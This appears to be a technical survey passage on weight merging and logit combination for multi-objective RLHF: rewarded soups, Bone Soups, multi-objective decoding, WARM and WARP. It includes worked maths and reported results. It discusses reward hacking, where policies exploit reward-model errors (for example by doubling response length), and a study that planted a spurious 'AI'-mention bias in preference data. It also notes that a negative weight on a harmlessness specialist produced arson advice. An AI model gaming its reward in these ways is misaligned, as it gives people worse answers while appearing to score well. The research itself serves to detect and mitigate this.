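The simplest way to choose λ is to set it equal to the preference weight μ. If a user gives harmlessness a quarter of the total importance, the harmlessness specialist's weights count for a quarter of the average. The other way is to score several merges on validation data and keep the best. In the captioning experiment with BLEU1 and ROUGE, both methods came close to the best result any λ could give.

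Setting λ = μ needs no extra scoring, but it depends on the units of the rewards. Take five invented merges, and a user with μ = 0.25:

| λ | R₁ | R₂ | 0.75R₁ + 0.25R₂ | Same sum with R₂ multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6.50 | 11.00 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4 | **6.63** | 15.63 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 19.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.88 | **21.75** |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3.50 | 21.50 |

On the original scale, the best choice is λ = 0.25, which matches the simple rule. If the second reward model's scores are multiplied by ten, the best choice becomes λ = 0.75, even though the models being merged are the same. The simple rule still gives 0.25. Reward models often use different scales, so a developer who wants to set λ = μ should first put the rewards on a common one. Validation finds the best of the tested merges for the developer's chosen sum, but the developer still has to make sure that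 the sum expresses what the user wants.

Validation can also show that no merge is good enough. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes setting λ = μ as simpler and more efficient, but warns that merging very different specialists can produce a policy that performs poorly on every objective. A developer who set λ = μ without scoring the merged policy would not notice this failure.

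Some preferences can't be written as a weighted sum of rewards. A hospital might want the most helpful model whose harmlessness stays above a fixed level, and no single μ encodes that requirement. A developer who scores the merges on validation data can apply the hospital's rule directly to those scores. Rame and colleagues' guarantee covers only weighted sums, and they acknowledge that such sums can't represent every human preference.

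### Soups for individual users

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method for individual users in *Personalized Soups*, a few months after Rame and colleagues. They defined three pairs of opposing preferences for responses: simple enough for an elementary school student or readable only by a PhD student in the field, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one policy for each preference, starting from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the method averages the weights of the three matching policies, so six policies are enough for all eight combinations.

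The main competitor was a form of reward mixing with a single policy. Its prompts stated all three preferences, its reward was the average of the three scores, and it trained on all eight combinations. Jang and colleagues compared these methods and four simpler ones on 50 prompts, with both GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers as judges. For each pair of responses, the winner was the one that did better across the user's three preferences, and ties didn't count. The two kinds of judge disagreed about which method was best:

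| Judge | Average win rate, soups | Average win rate, reward mixing | Soups directly against reward mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.23% | 52.49% | 53.04% |
| Crowdworkers | 55.29% | 58.70% | 43.79% |

The crowdworkers' judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels for training. However, both methods learned from those labels, so this overlap doesn't explain why the soups did better with GPT-4 as the judge. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, and Jang and colleagues had used the same prompts to decide which checkpoint of each policy to keep, which may have inflated the scores of the methods that involved such a choice. Both methods still had higher average win rates than stating the preferences in the prompt without further training.

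The soups had a clearer advantage when Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain the reward-mixing policy on all 16, while the soups needed only two new policies. The soups won 59.06% of the comparisons between the two methods, this time with GPT-4 as the only judge. Ten pairs of preferences would produce 1,024 combinations, but the soups would need only 20 policies.

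These merges avoided the hardest conflicts. Each user picks one side of every pair, so Jang and colleagues never averaged a friendly policy with an unfriendly one. Some combinations, such as concise answers at PhD level, do involve tension, but less than direct opposites would. Personalization also sacrificed some general quality. When GPT-4 compared responses without reference to the user's preferences, a policy trained with ordinary RLHF came first, and the soups were about level with the original Tulu-7B.

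Rame and colleagues also worry that personal models could reinforce users' biases and polarize public debate further. They support limits on personalization and suggest that developers could set them through the choice of specialists. Because changing λ keeps the model's weights between those of the specialists, developers would need to inspect the rewards carefully before training.

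## Does the interpolated model give the best available compromise?

A merged model can fall short of the best compromise in two ways. All the merges may lie below the Pareto front, so whatever λ the developer picks, some other model would do better on both rewards. Fixing this requires merging different models or combining them in another way. Alternatively, a good merge may exist, but the usual rule of setting λ equal to the preference weight μ selects a different one. In that case, scoring more merges can help the developer find a better λ.

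### What the quadratic case guarantees

The main theoretical support for rewarded soups is a calculation by Rame and colleagues. Suppose each reward R_i peaks at its specialist's weights θ_i and falls with the squared distance from them:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖².

The number η_i says how sharply the reward falls, and it is the same in every direction. To maximize a user's weighted sum Σμ_iR_i, set its gradient to zero. This gives Σμ_iη_i(θ − θ_i) = 0, so the best weights are

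θ* = Σμ_iη_iθ_i / Σμ_iη_i.

This is a weighted average of the specialists, so the best possible model is a rewarded soup. However, its coefficients are proportional to μ_iη_i, so they equal μ_i only when the rewards fall equally sharply. If a user cares equally about two rewards and the second falls four times as sharply, the second specialist should get 80% of the weight. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its η by ten, which is why the best λ in the earlier table of invented merges depended on the units of the rewards.

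Real rewards need not fall equally fast in every direction. Some weights might matter a lot for harmlessness and hardly at all for helpfulness. The Hessian, the matrix of a reward's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Rame and colleagues also treat two rewards with diagonal Hessians, where each weight j has its own curvatures η₁ʲ and η₂ʲ. The best value for each weight is still an average of the two specialists' values, but every weight now has its own coefficient:

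λʲ = μη₂ʲ / ((1 − μ)η₁ʲ + μη₂ʲ).

A soup uses one λ for all the weights, so it can match the optimum for every μ only if the ratio of the two curvatures is the same for every weight on which the specialists differ. This ratio is the same when one Hessian is a constant multiple of the other.

When the two rewards differ only moderately in curvature, merging gives close to the best available compromise. Suppose two specialists each score 1 on their own reward and 0 on the other. In the quadratic case, their even merge averages 0.75 over the two rewards. If the curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 in any direction, no model can average more than 0.78. With a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92.

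Merging with a separate coefficient for each weight would remove the problem, but Rame and colleagues note that estimating the curvatures is difficult for networks with billions of weights. Their guarantee also assumes that each specialist has reached the peak of its reward, but a KL penalty normally stops a policy before it reaches it.

### A counterexample with two weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example that breaks the curvature condition. The model has two weights, x and y, and the rewards are

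r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The rewards curve equally in x, but r₂ curves four times as sharply in y. For a user who cares equally about both, the options compare as follows:

| Model | Weights (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Specialist for r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
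| Soup with λ = μ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best soup, λ = 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best possible model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The merged weights are (1 + 2λ, 1 − 2λ), which give rewards of −8λ² and −20(1 − λ)². The average reward, −4λ² − 10(1 − λ)², is highest at λ = 5/7. The best possible model uses a coefficient of 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y, so merging with a single λ can't produce it.

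The soup with λ = μ falls 0.9 short of the optimum. About 0.64 of that comes from choosing the wrong λ, which validation would correct. The other 0.26 comes from interpolation itself.

The even soup is also off the Pareto front. A model at (1.6, −0.26) scores −1.95 and −4.15, which beats the soup's −2 and −5 on both rewards. Every merge strictly between these two specialists is off the front.

Linear mode connectivity holds throughout because both rewards are concave (they curve downward everywhere). The equal-weight merge scores −2 and −5, far above the −4 and −10 that connectivity requires. A curve of merges well above the straight line between the specialists is therefore not evidence that the merges are Pareto-optimal.

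### Training the ingredients on mixed rewards

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to train every ingredient on a mixture of the rewards. With two rewards, the ingredients maximize

h₁ = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂ and h₂ = (1 − s)·r₁ + s·r₂,

where s is between 0.5 and 1. Setting s = 1 would give an ordinary rewarded soup. In the example, s = 0.6 puts the ingredients at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their even merge, (2, −0.58), averages −2.601, almost exactly the optimum. Both ingredients are already on the front and close to the requested balance, so the line between them has little room to stray from it.

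The merging coefficients must now allow for the mixing. The model trained on h₁ with s = 0.6 already has a 60:40 balance, so a user who wants 60:40 should get that model unmerged. In general, Xie and colleagues put the mixtures into the columns of a matrix B and solve Bλ = μ, which gives λ = B⁻¹μ. For two rewards, the first ingredient's coefficient is

λ₁ = (μ₁ − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1).

With s = 0.6, a user who wants 70:30 gets coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. This is extrapolation, since the merged weights lie outside the range between the two ingredients. Extrapolation can do harm at the extremes. In the example, a user who cares only about r₁ gets coefficients of 3 and −2, and the resulting model scores −0.87 on r₁, compared with 0 for the ordinary specialist. A larger s requires less extrapolation but moves the ingredients back toward the original specialists. Xie and colleagues tried s =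 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each candidate for 20% of the usual steps. For two rewards, this search adds at most 1.2 full training runs to the two that a soup already requires.

They compared the methods on Llama-2 7B by hypervolume, where higher is better:

| Rewards | Rewarded soup | Combined logits | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | **1.24** |
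| Helpfulness and humor | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | **1.24** |
| Faithfulness and preference in summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | **1.23** | 1.12 |

Shi and colleagues' method of combining logits is covered below. Rewards-in-Context uses supervised training to teach one model to follow reward targets written in the prompt. On summaries, it had the largest hypervolume, but only 6 of its 11 preference settings gave models on its front, compared with all 11 for Bone Soup. It also scored 0.82 out of 1 for controllability, which measures how reliably the results follow the requested preferences, compared with 1.00 for Bone Soup. The ordinary soup scored only 0.84 for controllability on helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests setting λ = μ can give the wrong balance in practice too.

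In a smaller model that wrote long answers to questions, Bone Soup's lead over rewarded soups was narrower, at 0.35 to 0.28, 0.86 to 0.82 and 0.20 to 0.17 on three pairs of rewards. The lead depended on solving for the coefficients. When Xie and colleagues merged the same ingredients with λ = μ instead, the merged model did worse than a rewarded soup on one pair and only slightly better on the other two. With s = 0.6, setting λ = μ can only produce balances between 40:60 and 60:40, whatever the user asks for.

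Using a mixture seems to matter more than which mixture is used. Xie and colleagues also tried eight randomly constructed matrices, and all eight ranked above rewarded soups on every pair.

The geometry of the example may not explain the whole gain. Training on factuality alone was unstable. The policy drifted quickly from its starting model, and the run had to stop early. A policy trained on mixed rewards ended with higher factuality, even though factuality counted for less in its training. Xie and colleagues also moved their merged models further from the SFT model, which improved helpfulness and harmlessness. All the scores came from reward models or GPT-4 rather than from people.

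### When the best policy is not an interpolation

The quadratic calculation leaves out the KL penalty that RLHF normally uses. With the penalty, the best policy for a reward R has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Shi and colleagues proved that even if every specialist is optimal in this sense, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards need not be an interpolation of them.

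The proof uses a network that chooses among three responses. Each of three rewards gives one point to a different response, the reference model assigns all three responses equal probability, and β = 1. Each response's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability, is the product of two weights. In specialist i, both weights for response i are 1 and all the others are 0. After merging, both weights for response i equal λ_i, so its logit is λ_i².

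For a user with preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any constant because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Producing these logits requires merging coefficients of √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). These sum to at least 1.39, but interpolation coefficients must sum to 1, so no choice of λ works. Setting λ = μ gives logits of about 0, 0.11 and 0.44, which favor the preferred responses too weakly.

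The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or how much reward a typical merge loses. Shi and colleagues also identify a case with no loss. If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights also averages their logits, which is optimal.

### Combining logits instead of weights

To see why, take the logarithm of the formula for each specialist and rearrange it:

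R_i(x, y)/β = log π_i(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z_i(x).

Then substitute these rewards into the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum Σμ_iR_i:

log π* = log π_ref + Σμ_i(log π_i − log π_ref) + constant = Σμ_i log π_i + constant.

The reference model cancels out because the preference weights sum to one. The best policy is therefore proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight μ_i. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, applies this formula one token at a time. It runs every specialist on the text so far, averages their logits using the weights μ, and picks the highest-scoring token. If the specialists are optimal and share the same β and reference model, the weights μ are exactly right. But the formula applies to whole responses, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that using it token by token may reduce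 quality.

Averaging logits is different from prediction ensembling, which averages probabilities. Suppose a model has to choose between a dangerous continuation and a safe one. If a model trained for helpfulness gives the dangerous one a 50% chance and a model trained for harmlessness gives it 0.01%, averaging their probabilities equally gives it about 25%. Averaging their logits equally gives it about 1%, because a very low probability from either model has much more effect on the result.

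Shi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B with specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights, it averaged 0.44 over the three rewards and the rewarded soup averaged 0.39, an improvement of 12.8%. The scores of the separate specialists put this gain in perspective:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
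| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humor specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | **0.66** |
| Rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Combined logits | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Combining logits gave more harmlessness and humor than the soup but less helpfulness, so neither dominates the other. The humor specialist had a higher average than both. A developer who wanted the highest average of these three scores should have deployed that specialist unmerged, and validation over all values of λ would have found it. The soup's harmlessness and humor were below the plain averages of the specialists' scores (0.31 and 0.60), so the connectivity condition failed for two of the three rewards.

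Of the ten weightings that mixed all three rewards, combined logits had the higher weighted score in seven and the soup in three. In all three of the soup's wins, helpfulness had a weight of at least 0.4. These wins don't contradict the theory, because it concerns reward minus the KL penalty and the table shows only reward.

Reward mixing still beat combined logits on harmlessness and humor. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, combined logits and rewarded soups had nearly equal hypervolumes on all three pairs. The evidence that combining logits beats merging in practice is therefore much weaker than the theoretical case for it.

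The method also needs the extra compute and memory of prediction ensembling. Shi and colleagues reduce memory use by storing the specialists as LoRA adapters on one shared model, but each adapter still has to run.

In return, the specialists can have different sizes and architectures as long as they split text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion weights and two general models with 13 billion each. One combination solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems, while the coding model alone solved 41.7%.

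Negative preference weights also work when combining logits, which creates a risk of misuse. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, combining logits produced fluent advice on arson, while merging the models' parameters with the same coefficients produced a single repeated word. Anyone who can run a safety-trained specialist this way can use it to make another model more harmful. The failed merge also suggests that extrapolation is risky, although Bone Soup's ingredients were trained on similar mixtures, so they are probably closer together and safer to extrapolate from.

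### Learning the coefficients from feedback

All these methods assume that the user can state a preference weight for every reward. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, instead learn the coefficients from the user's choices between pairs of responses. They first train a library of specialists, then combine logits as

logit = (1 − Σλ_k)·logit_ref + Σλ_k·logit_k.

The coefficients λ can be negative and need not sum to one, so they also control how far the combined policy moves from the reference model. When they sum to one, the formula reduces to Shi and colleagues'. Each specialist gives every response a score based on how much more likely the response is under the specialist than under the reference model. Finding the λ that best fits the user's choices is then ordinary logistic regression, with one unknown per specialist.

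Chow and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 3 models in three tasks, with five simulated users in each. They used ordinary RLHF on each user's own feedback as a practical upper limit. With the 4-billion-weight model, their method reached 83% of that limit on general questions, 88% on prompts for image generation and 72% on sleep coaching. It also beat personalized soups, even after they tuned the soups' coefficients, which fits the argument that interpolation itself has limits.

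The library needs enough specialists to cover what users want. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than 7 of the 30 specialists for general questions, 5 of the 32 for image prompts and 13 of the 15 for sleep coaching.

Chow and colleagues also prove a limit on how far their combined policy can fall below the best one for a given user. The proof assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. Even if the specialists can reproduce the ideal policy exactly, the bound stays above zero, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight. The theory also assumes that the specialists differ only at the output layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging logits. The experiments used LoRA adapters throughout the network, so the good results don't directly confirm the theorem.

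Learned coefficients are still the same for every prompt, but a user may want the helpful specialist for a question about yogurt and the harmless one for a question about explosives. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) addresses this with small gating networks that set the mixture based on both the prompt and the user's preferences. The gates combine the specialists' internal activations layer by layer, so the result is no longer a single set of averaged weights.

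## Does averaging reward models make them harder to exploit?

The methods described so far mostly rely on reward models to train policies and to compare merges, but reward models make mistakes. In reward hacking, a policy learns to exploit those mistakes, so its score rises while its responses get worse. The policies that refused to discuss yogurt were a mild case. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced a severe case by training Gemma2-2B, which has 2 billion weights, against an ordinary reward model. The reward kept climbing, but the responses more than doubled in length, and a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred them to the SFT model's responses only 0.1% of the time after a correction for length.

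*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces reward hacking to two causes. One is that the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the preference data, which developers usually collect before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model must then score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Its scores for such text can be too extreme, which draws the policy even further from the preference data.

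The other cause is inconsistent labels. People who compare responses get tired or misunderstand the task, and may judge quality by simple signs such as length, bullet points or politeness. The labelers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A reward model that memorizes mistaken labels gives the policy more errors to exploit.

A KL penalty helps prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model, but it can also limit real improvement. Prediction ensembling with M reward models cuts the effect of one model's mistake to 1/M, but all M models must score every response during training. WARM (weight averaged reward models) is an attempt to get the same protection from a single model.

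### How WARM works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the SFT model and add a final layer that turns its internal features into a score. Train this layer alone first, so that every run starts with the same usable layer.
2. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference data, with slightly different settings.
3. Average the weights equally, θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M, and use the result as the reward model.

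Unlike the models in a rewarded soup, the reward models being averaged all learn the same goal. Averaging is meant to cancel out their separate mistakes, so the models must differ, but not so much that linear mode connectivity no longer holds.

Ramé and colleagues get this variety by showing each copy the data in a different order. They also vary the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate, the share of the network randomly switched off at each training step, between 5% and 10%. In some experiments, the copies also start from different checkpoints of one SFT run, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Much earlier checkpoints would produce less accurate reward models. Averaging several checkpoints from one reward-model run would take less compute, but it worked less well because late checkpoints were too similar and early ones too inaccurate.

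### Why shared features survive averaging

To first order, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the predictions. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why the two can still differ when labels are noisy.

Suppose a response has several features, such as accuracy, politeness or a certain phrase, and each training run either learns to use a feature or ignores it. The first of the network's two layers detects features, and the second adds them up to give a score. For a given feature, let f be 1 in the runs that learn it and 0 in the others. The second layer counts a feature only if the first detects it, so f describes both layers, and the feature's weight in one run's score is f × f.

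Let p be the share of runs that learn the feature. An ensemble multiplies first and then averages:

mean(f × f) = mean(f) = p,

because f² = f when f is 0 or 1. WARM averages each layer first, and the merged network then multiplies the results:

mean(f) × mean(f) = p².

With ten runs, the weights are:

| Runs that learn the feature | Weight in an ensemble | Weight in an averaged model |
|---|---|---|
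| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both an ensemble and a weight-averaged model. A feature that only three of ten runs learn keeps 30% of its weight in the ensemble but 9% in the averaged model. If different runs memorize different labeling errors, averaging the weights should suppress those errors more than an ensemble does.

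The derivation needs strong assumptions. The features must be unrelated to one another and appear in each response with very little noise, and a run must learn a feature completely or not at all. Ramé and colleagues also assume unlimited training data and take the limit of infinitely many runs, where p becomes the probability that a run learns the feature.

With L layers instead of two, the same reasoning gives p^L. In a network with ten layers, a feature that nine of the ten runs learned would keep only 35% of its weight, and one that three runs learned would almost vanish. Real fine-tuned copies can't be this different, because averaged models and ensembles usually have nearly the same accuracy. The copies inherit most of their features from the same pre-trained model, so they probably differ more in how strongly they use a feature than in whether they use it. If half the runs use a feature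 at strength 0.9 in both layers and half at 1.1, the ensemble gives it a weight of 1.01 and the averaged model gives it 1. The p² rule therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

Ramé and colleagues tested the direction of the p² rule's prediction by swapping 25% of the training labels. The averaged models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensembles did. They also fitted the correct training labels slightly less well, but did better on new kinds of responses. These results match the prediction. The gain on new responses was small, however. For one pair of reward models, accuracy stayed between about 70.8% and 71.6%, whether the researchers averaged the weights or the predictions.

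### Results on summaries

The main experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and several sizes of PaLM, a family of Google language models from 2023:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Reward models to be averaged | PaLM-XXS, the smallest |
| Policy | PaLM-XS |
| Separate reward model used to detect hacking | PaLM-XS |
| Source of the preference labels, and final judge | PaLM-L, the largest |

The training data consisted of comparisons between summaries by versions of GPT-3. To test the reward models on unfamiliar responses, Ramé and colleagues made 92,000 comparisons between summaries by various PaLM-XS models. Averaging two reward models raised accuracy on this test by less than one percentage point, from about 76%. They also used this test to choose which models to average, ranking ten by accuracy and keeping the best two, best six or all ten.

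These small gains in accuracy led to much larger gains when the reward models guided a policy. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights never change, so the policy can't drift into unfamiliar text. Summaries that WARM selected beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other reward model's selections beat those of WARM with six models.

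A policy trained by reinforcement learning for 3,500 steps with the six-model average won 99.8% of comparisons against the SFT model and 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging all ten reward models delayed reward hacking, though it still occurred eventually. Using all ten didn't improve the best result, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

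WARM also beat prediction ensembling, but Ramé and colleagues only tested ensembles of two because larger ones were too computationally demanding to run, so the experiments don't show how an ensemble of six would have performed. WARM still did better when it averaged only two models, so averaging more models does not explain its whole advantage.

PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also produced the training labels. The win rates are therefore a fair test of whether the policies exploited errors that the small reward models made in imitating PaLM-L, but they can't reveal errors in PaLM-L's own preferences. If PaLM-L prefers a certain style for no good reason, every reward model learns that preference from the labels, and PaLM-L's final judgments then favor the policy that exploits it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that if every reward model relies mainly on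 length, the average probably will too.

### A bias that every run learns

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on deliberately biased preference data. They trained a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B to link answer quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy often gave either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of every four became a preference pair.

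When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one without the word "AI". But the good answers mentioned AI, so only the winning response contained the word in 41.21% of the preference pairs, and only the losing response did in 0.12%. The figures were similar when people labeled responses from the same policy, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

Hahm and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on this data. They measured how often each one preferred the "AI" version of two otherwise similar responses, and how often a policy mentioned AI after reinforcement learning against it:

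| Reward model | Preferred the "AI" version | Highest share of policy responses with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, and RRM adds training pairs designed to break accidental links between preferences and irrelevant features. Before reinforcement learning, 19.4% of the policy's responses mentioned AI. WARM did nothing to stop the bias from taking over, but it improved quality more than the other two methods. Its win rate against the original policy was above 90%, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM.

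The p² rule predicts WARM's failure, although Hahm and colleagues don't discuss it. Every run trains on the same preference data, in which the word "AI" is a very reliable sign of the winning response. If every run learns to reward it, then p = 1 and p² = 1, so averaging leaves the bias at full strength. The rule depends only on how many runs learn a feature, not on whether that feature is a good reason to prefer a response.

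Averaging could even strengthen a shared bias relative to a useful feature that fewer runs learn. If all ten runs learn to reward "AI" but only three learn to recognize a subtle factual error, the bias has about three times the weight of the useful feature in an ensemble and eleven times its weight in the averaged model.

The reward scores are consistent with this explanation. On the matched pairs, the "AI" versions scored 0.61 higher on average with the single reward model and 0.64 higher with WARM, but the overall standard deviation of the scores was 1.68 for the single model and only 0.97 for WARM. The gap was therefore 0.36 standard deviations with the single model and 0.66 with WARM. If averaging removed variation specific to individual runs and kept their shared tendency to score "AI" higher, the "AI" version would score higher in more pairs, as it did. But InfoRM also scored that version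 higher more often than the single model did, so the comparison doesn't prove that averaging was responsible.

A better reward model might not have solved the problem either. In the matched pairs, four reward models trained on other data preferred responses without "AI". But best-of-N sampling with each of them increased the share of responses that mentioned it, because the policy's best answers contained the word. Hahm and colleagues created this link between quality and bias on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A few affected examples may be enough, though, since the bias grew in a test with single reward models when just 5% of the preference pairs linked it to the winning response.

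### How WARM compares with other defenses

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, WARM prevented the collapse described at the start of this section. The policy's length-corrected win rate against the SFT model was 60.67%, compared with 0.1% without a defense. Four of the other seven methods they tested did no better than no defense. The best result, 70.81%, came from a simpler method that trains only one reward model. It replaces the reward with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response. This value cannot exceed 1, so the policy gains little from raising an already high score. The method changes only how training uses the score, so developers could combine it with WARM.

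Evidence on whether WARM beats prediction ensembling is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared InfoRM with several alternatives on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives InfoRM's average lead over each alternative (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost), so a smaller lead means a stronger alternative.

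| Opponent | Lead on helpfulness prompts | Lead on harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 47.4 | 60.4 |
| Single reward model with a KL penalty | 53.6 | 0.2 |
| WARM | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| Ensemble that averages scores | 20.7 | 32.7 |

WARM did better on average than a single reward model without a penalty, but the ensemble did better still, and this was true for all four models. On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, a KL penalty helped far more than WARM, but on helpfulness prompts it made the single reward model perform worse. These results suggest that developers who use WARM should still consider a KL penalty, particularly for harmlessness. Ramé and colleagues kept one in their experiments, though they found that WARM worked best with a weaker penalty than a single reward model needed.

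Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, got the opposite ranking on one of the same models, Llama3-8B, with WARM ahead of the ensemble. On helpfulness prompts, their own method won 56% of comparisons with WARM, which averaged six reward models, and 64% with the ensemble. On harmlessness prompts, it won 57% and 66%. Both studies used the same public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and GPT-4 judged both, so the ranking probably depends on details such as the number of reward models and their training settings. Both rankings are indirect, because each study compared WARM and the ensemble with its own method, not with each other.

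Averaging reward models can't add information missing from the preference data, but collecting new comparisons can. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with small models, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses each time. They compared using only the newest reward model, an ensemble of all of them, and an average of their weights. Some reward hacking remained after four rounds with every design. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far improved results dramatically. Hahm and colleagues also ran repeated rounds, using single reward models. By the fifth round, the growth of the "AI" bias had slowed substantially, but so had the improvement in quality.

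### Merging reward models with different goals

Ramé and colleagues also merged a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and found that the merged model captured both criteria. A developer could set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness when merging the reward models, then train a single policy against the merged model.

The simplified model suggests that the resulting balance may be more lopsided than λ implies. A feature that only the harmlessness model learned would get a weight of λ², and one that only the helpfulness model learned would get (1 − λ)². With λ = 0.25, these weights are about 0.06 and 0.56, a ratio of 1 to 9. Averaging the two models' scores would give the intended ratio of 1 to 3. Each new value of λ would also require another reinforcement learning run, which a rewarded soup avoids.

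## How does averaging policies balance reward against drift from the starting model?

WARM gives a policy fewer errors to exploit, but the developer must still decide how far the policy may drift from its starting model. In the usual RLHF objective, E[r] − β · KL, β sets the strength of the penalty on drift for the whole run. Suppose the SFT model gives one response a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores it one point above every alternative. Training to the optimum of this objective would raise that probability to 23% with β = 1, to 45% with β = 0.5 and to 99.96% with β = 0.1. The strong penalty would prevent most of the possible improvement if the response really is better, while the weak penalty would result in a bad response almost every time if the reward model is wrong. No value of β suits both cases, because the penalty depends only on the size of the drift and not on whether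 the change is an improvement.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on conversation prompts with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. They planned 9,000 steps per run. With no KL penalty, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, it levelled off at about −0.46, still well below what they later reached.

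Besides reward hacking, drift can cause a policy to lose abilities it learned in pre-training. Ramé and colleagues also found that the further a policy had drifted, the more similar its responses to the same prompt became. They therefore looked for policies with the highest reward at each level of KL.

Their method, WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), uses averaging at three stages:

1. During training, a moving average of the policy's weights replaces the SFT model as the reference for the KL penalty.
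2. After training, spherical interpolation merges several policies that trained separately on the same reward.
3. Ordinary interpolation then moves the merged policy part of the way back toward the starting model.

The resulting model can serve as the starting point for another round.

### A reference model that follows the policy

The reference in the first stage is an exponential moving average (EMA). After every training step, it moves a small fraction ρ of the way toward the current policy:

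θ_ema ← (1 − ρ)θ_ema + ρθ_policy, with ρ = 0.01.

At the start, the reference is the SFT model, so the penalty limits drift from that model as usual. After t steps, the SFT model's share of the reference is 0.99ᵗ, which falls to half after 69 steps and below 1% after 460. If the policy's weights moved at a steady speed, the reference would trail them by 99 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but total drift from the SFT model can keep growing throughout a 9,000-step run.

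With this moving reference and β = 0.1, the reward rose past the levels where both fixed-reference runs had stalled. A fixed reference with β = 0.01 did equally well at low KL, so the moving reference helped later in training, when the fixed penalty had become too restrictive. Halving ρ or doubling β gave slightly more reward for the same drift but slowed training.

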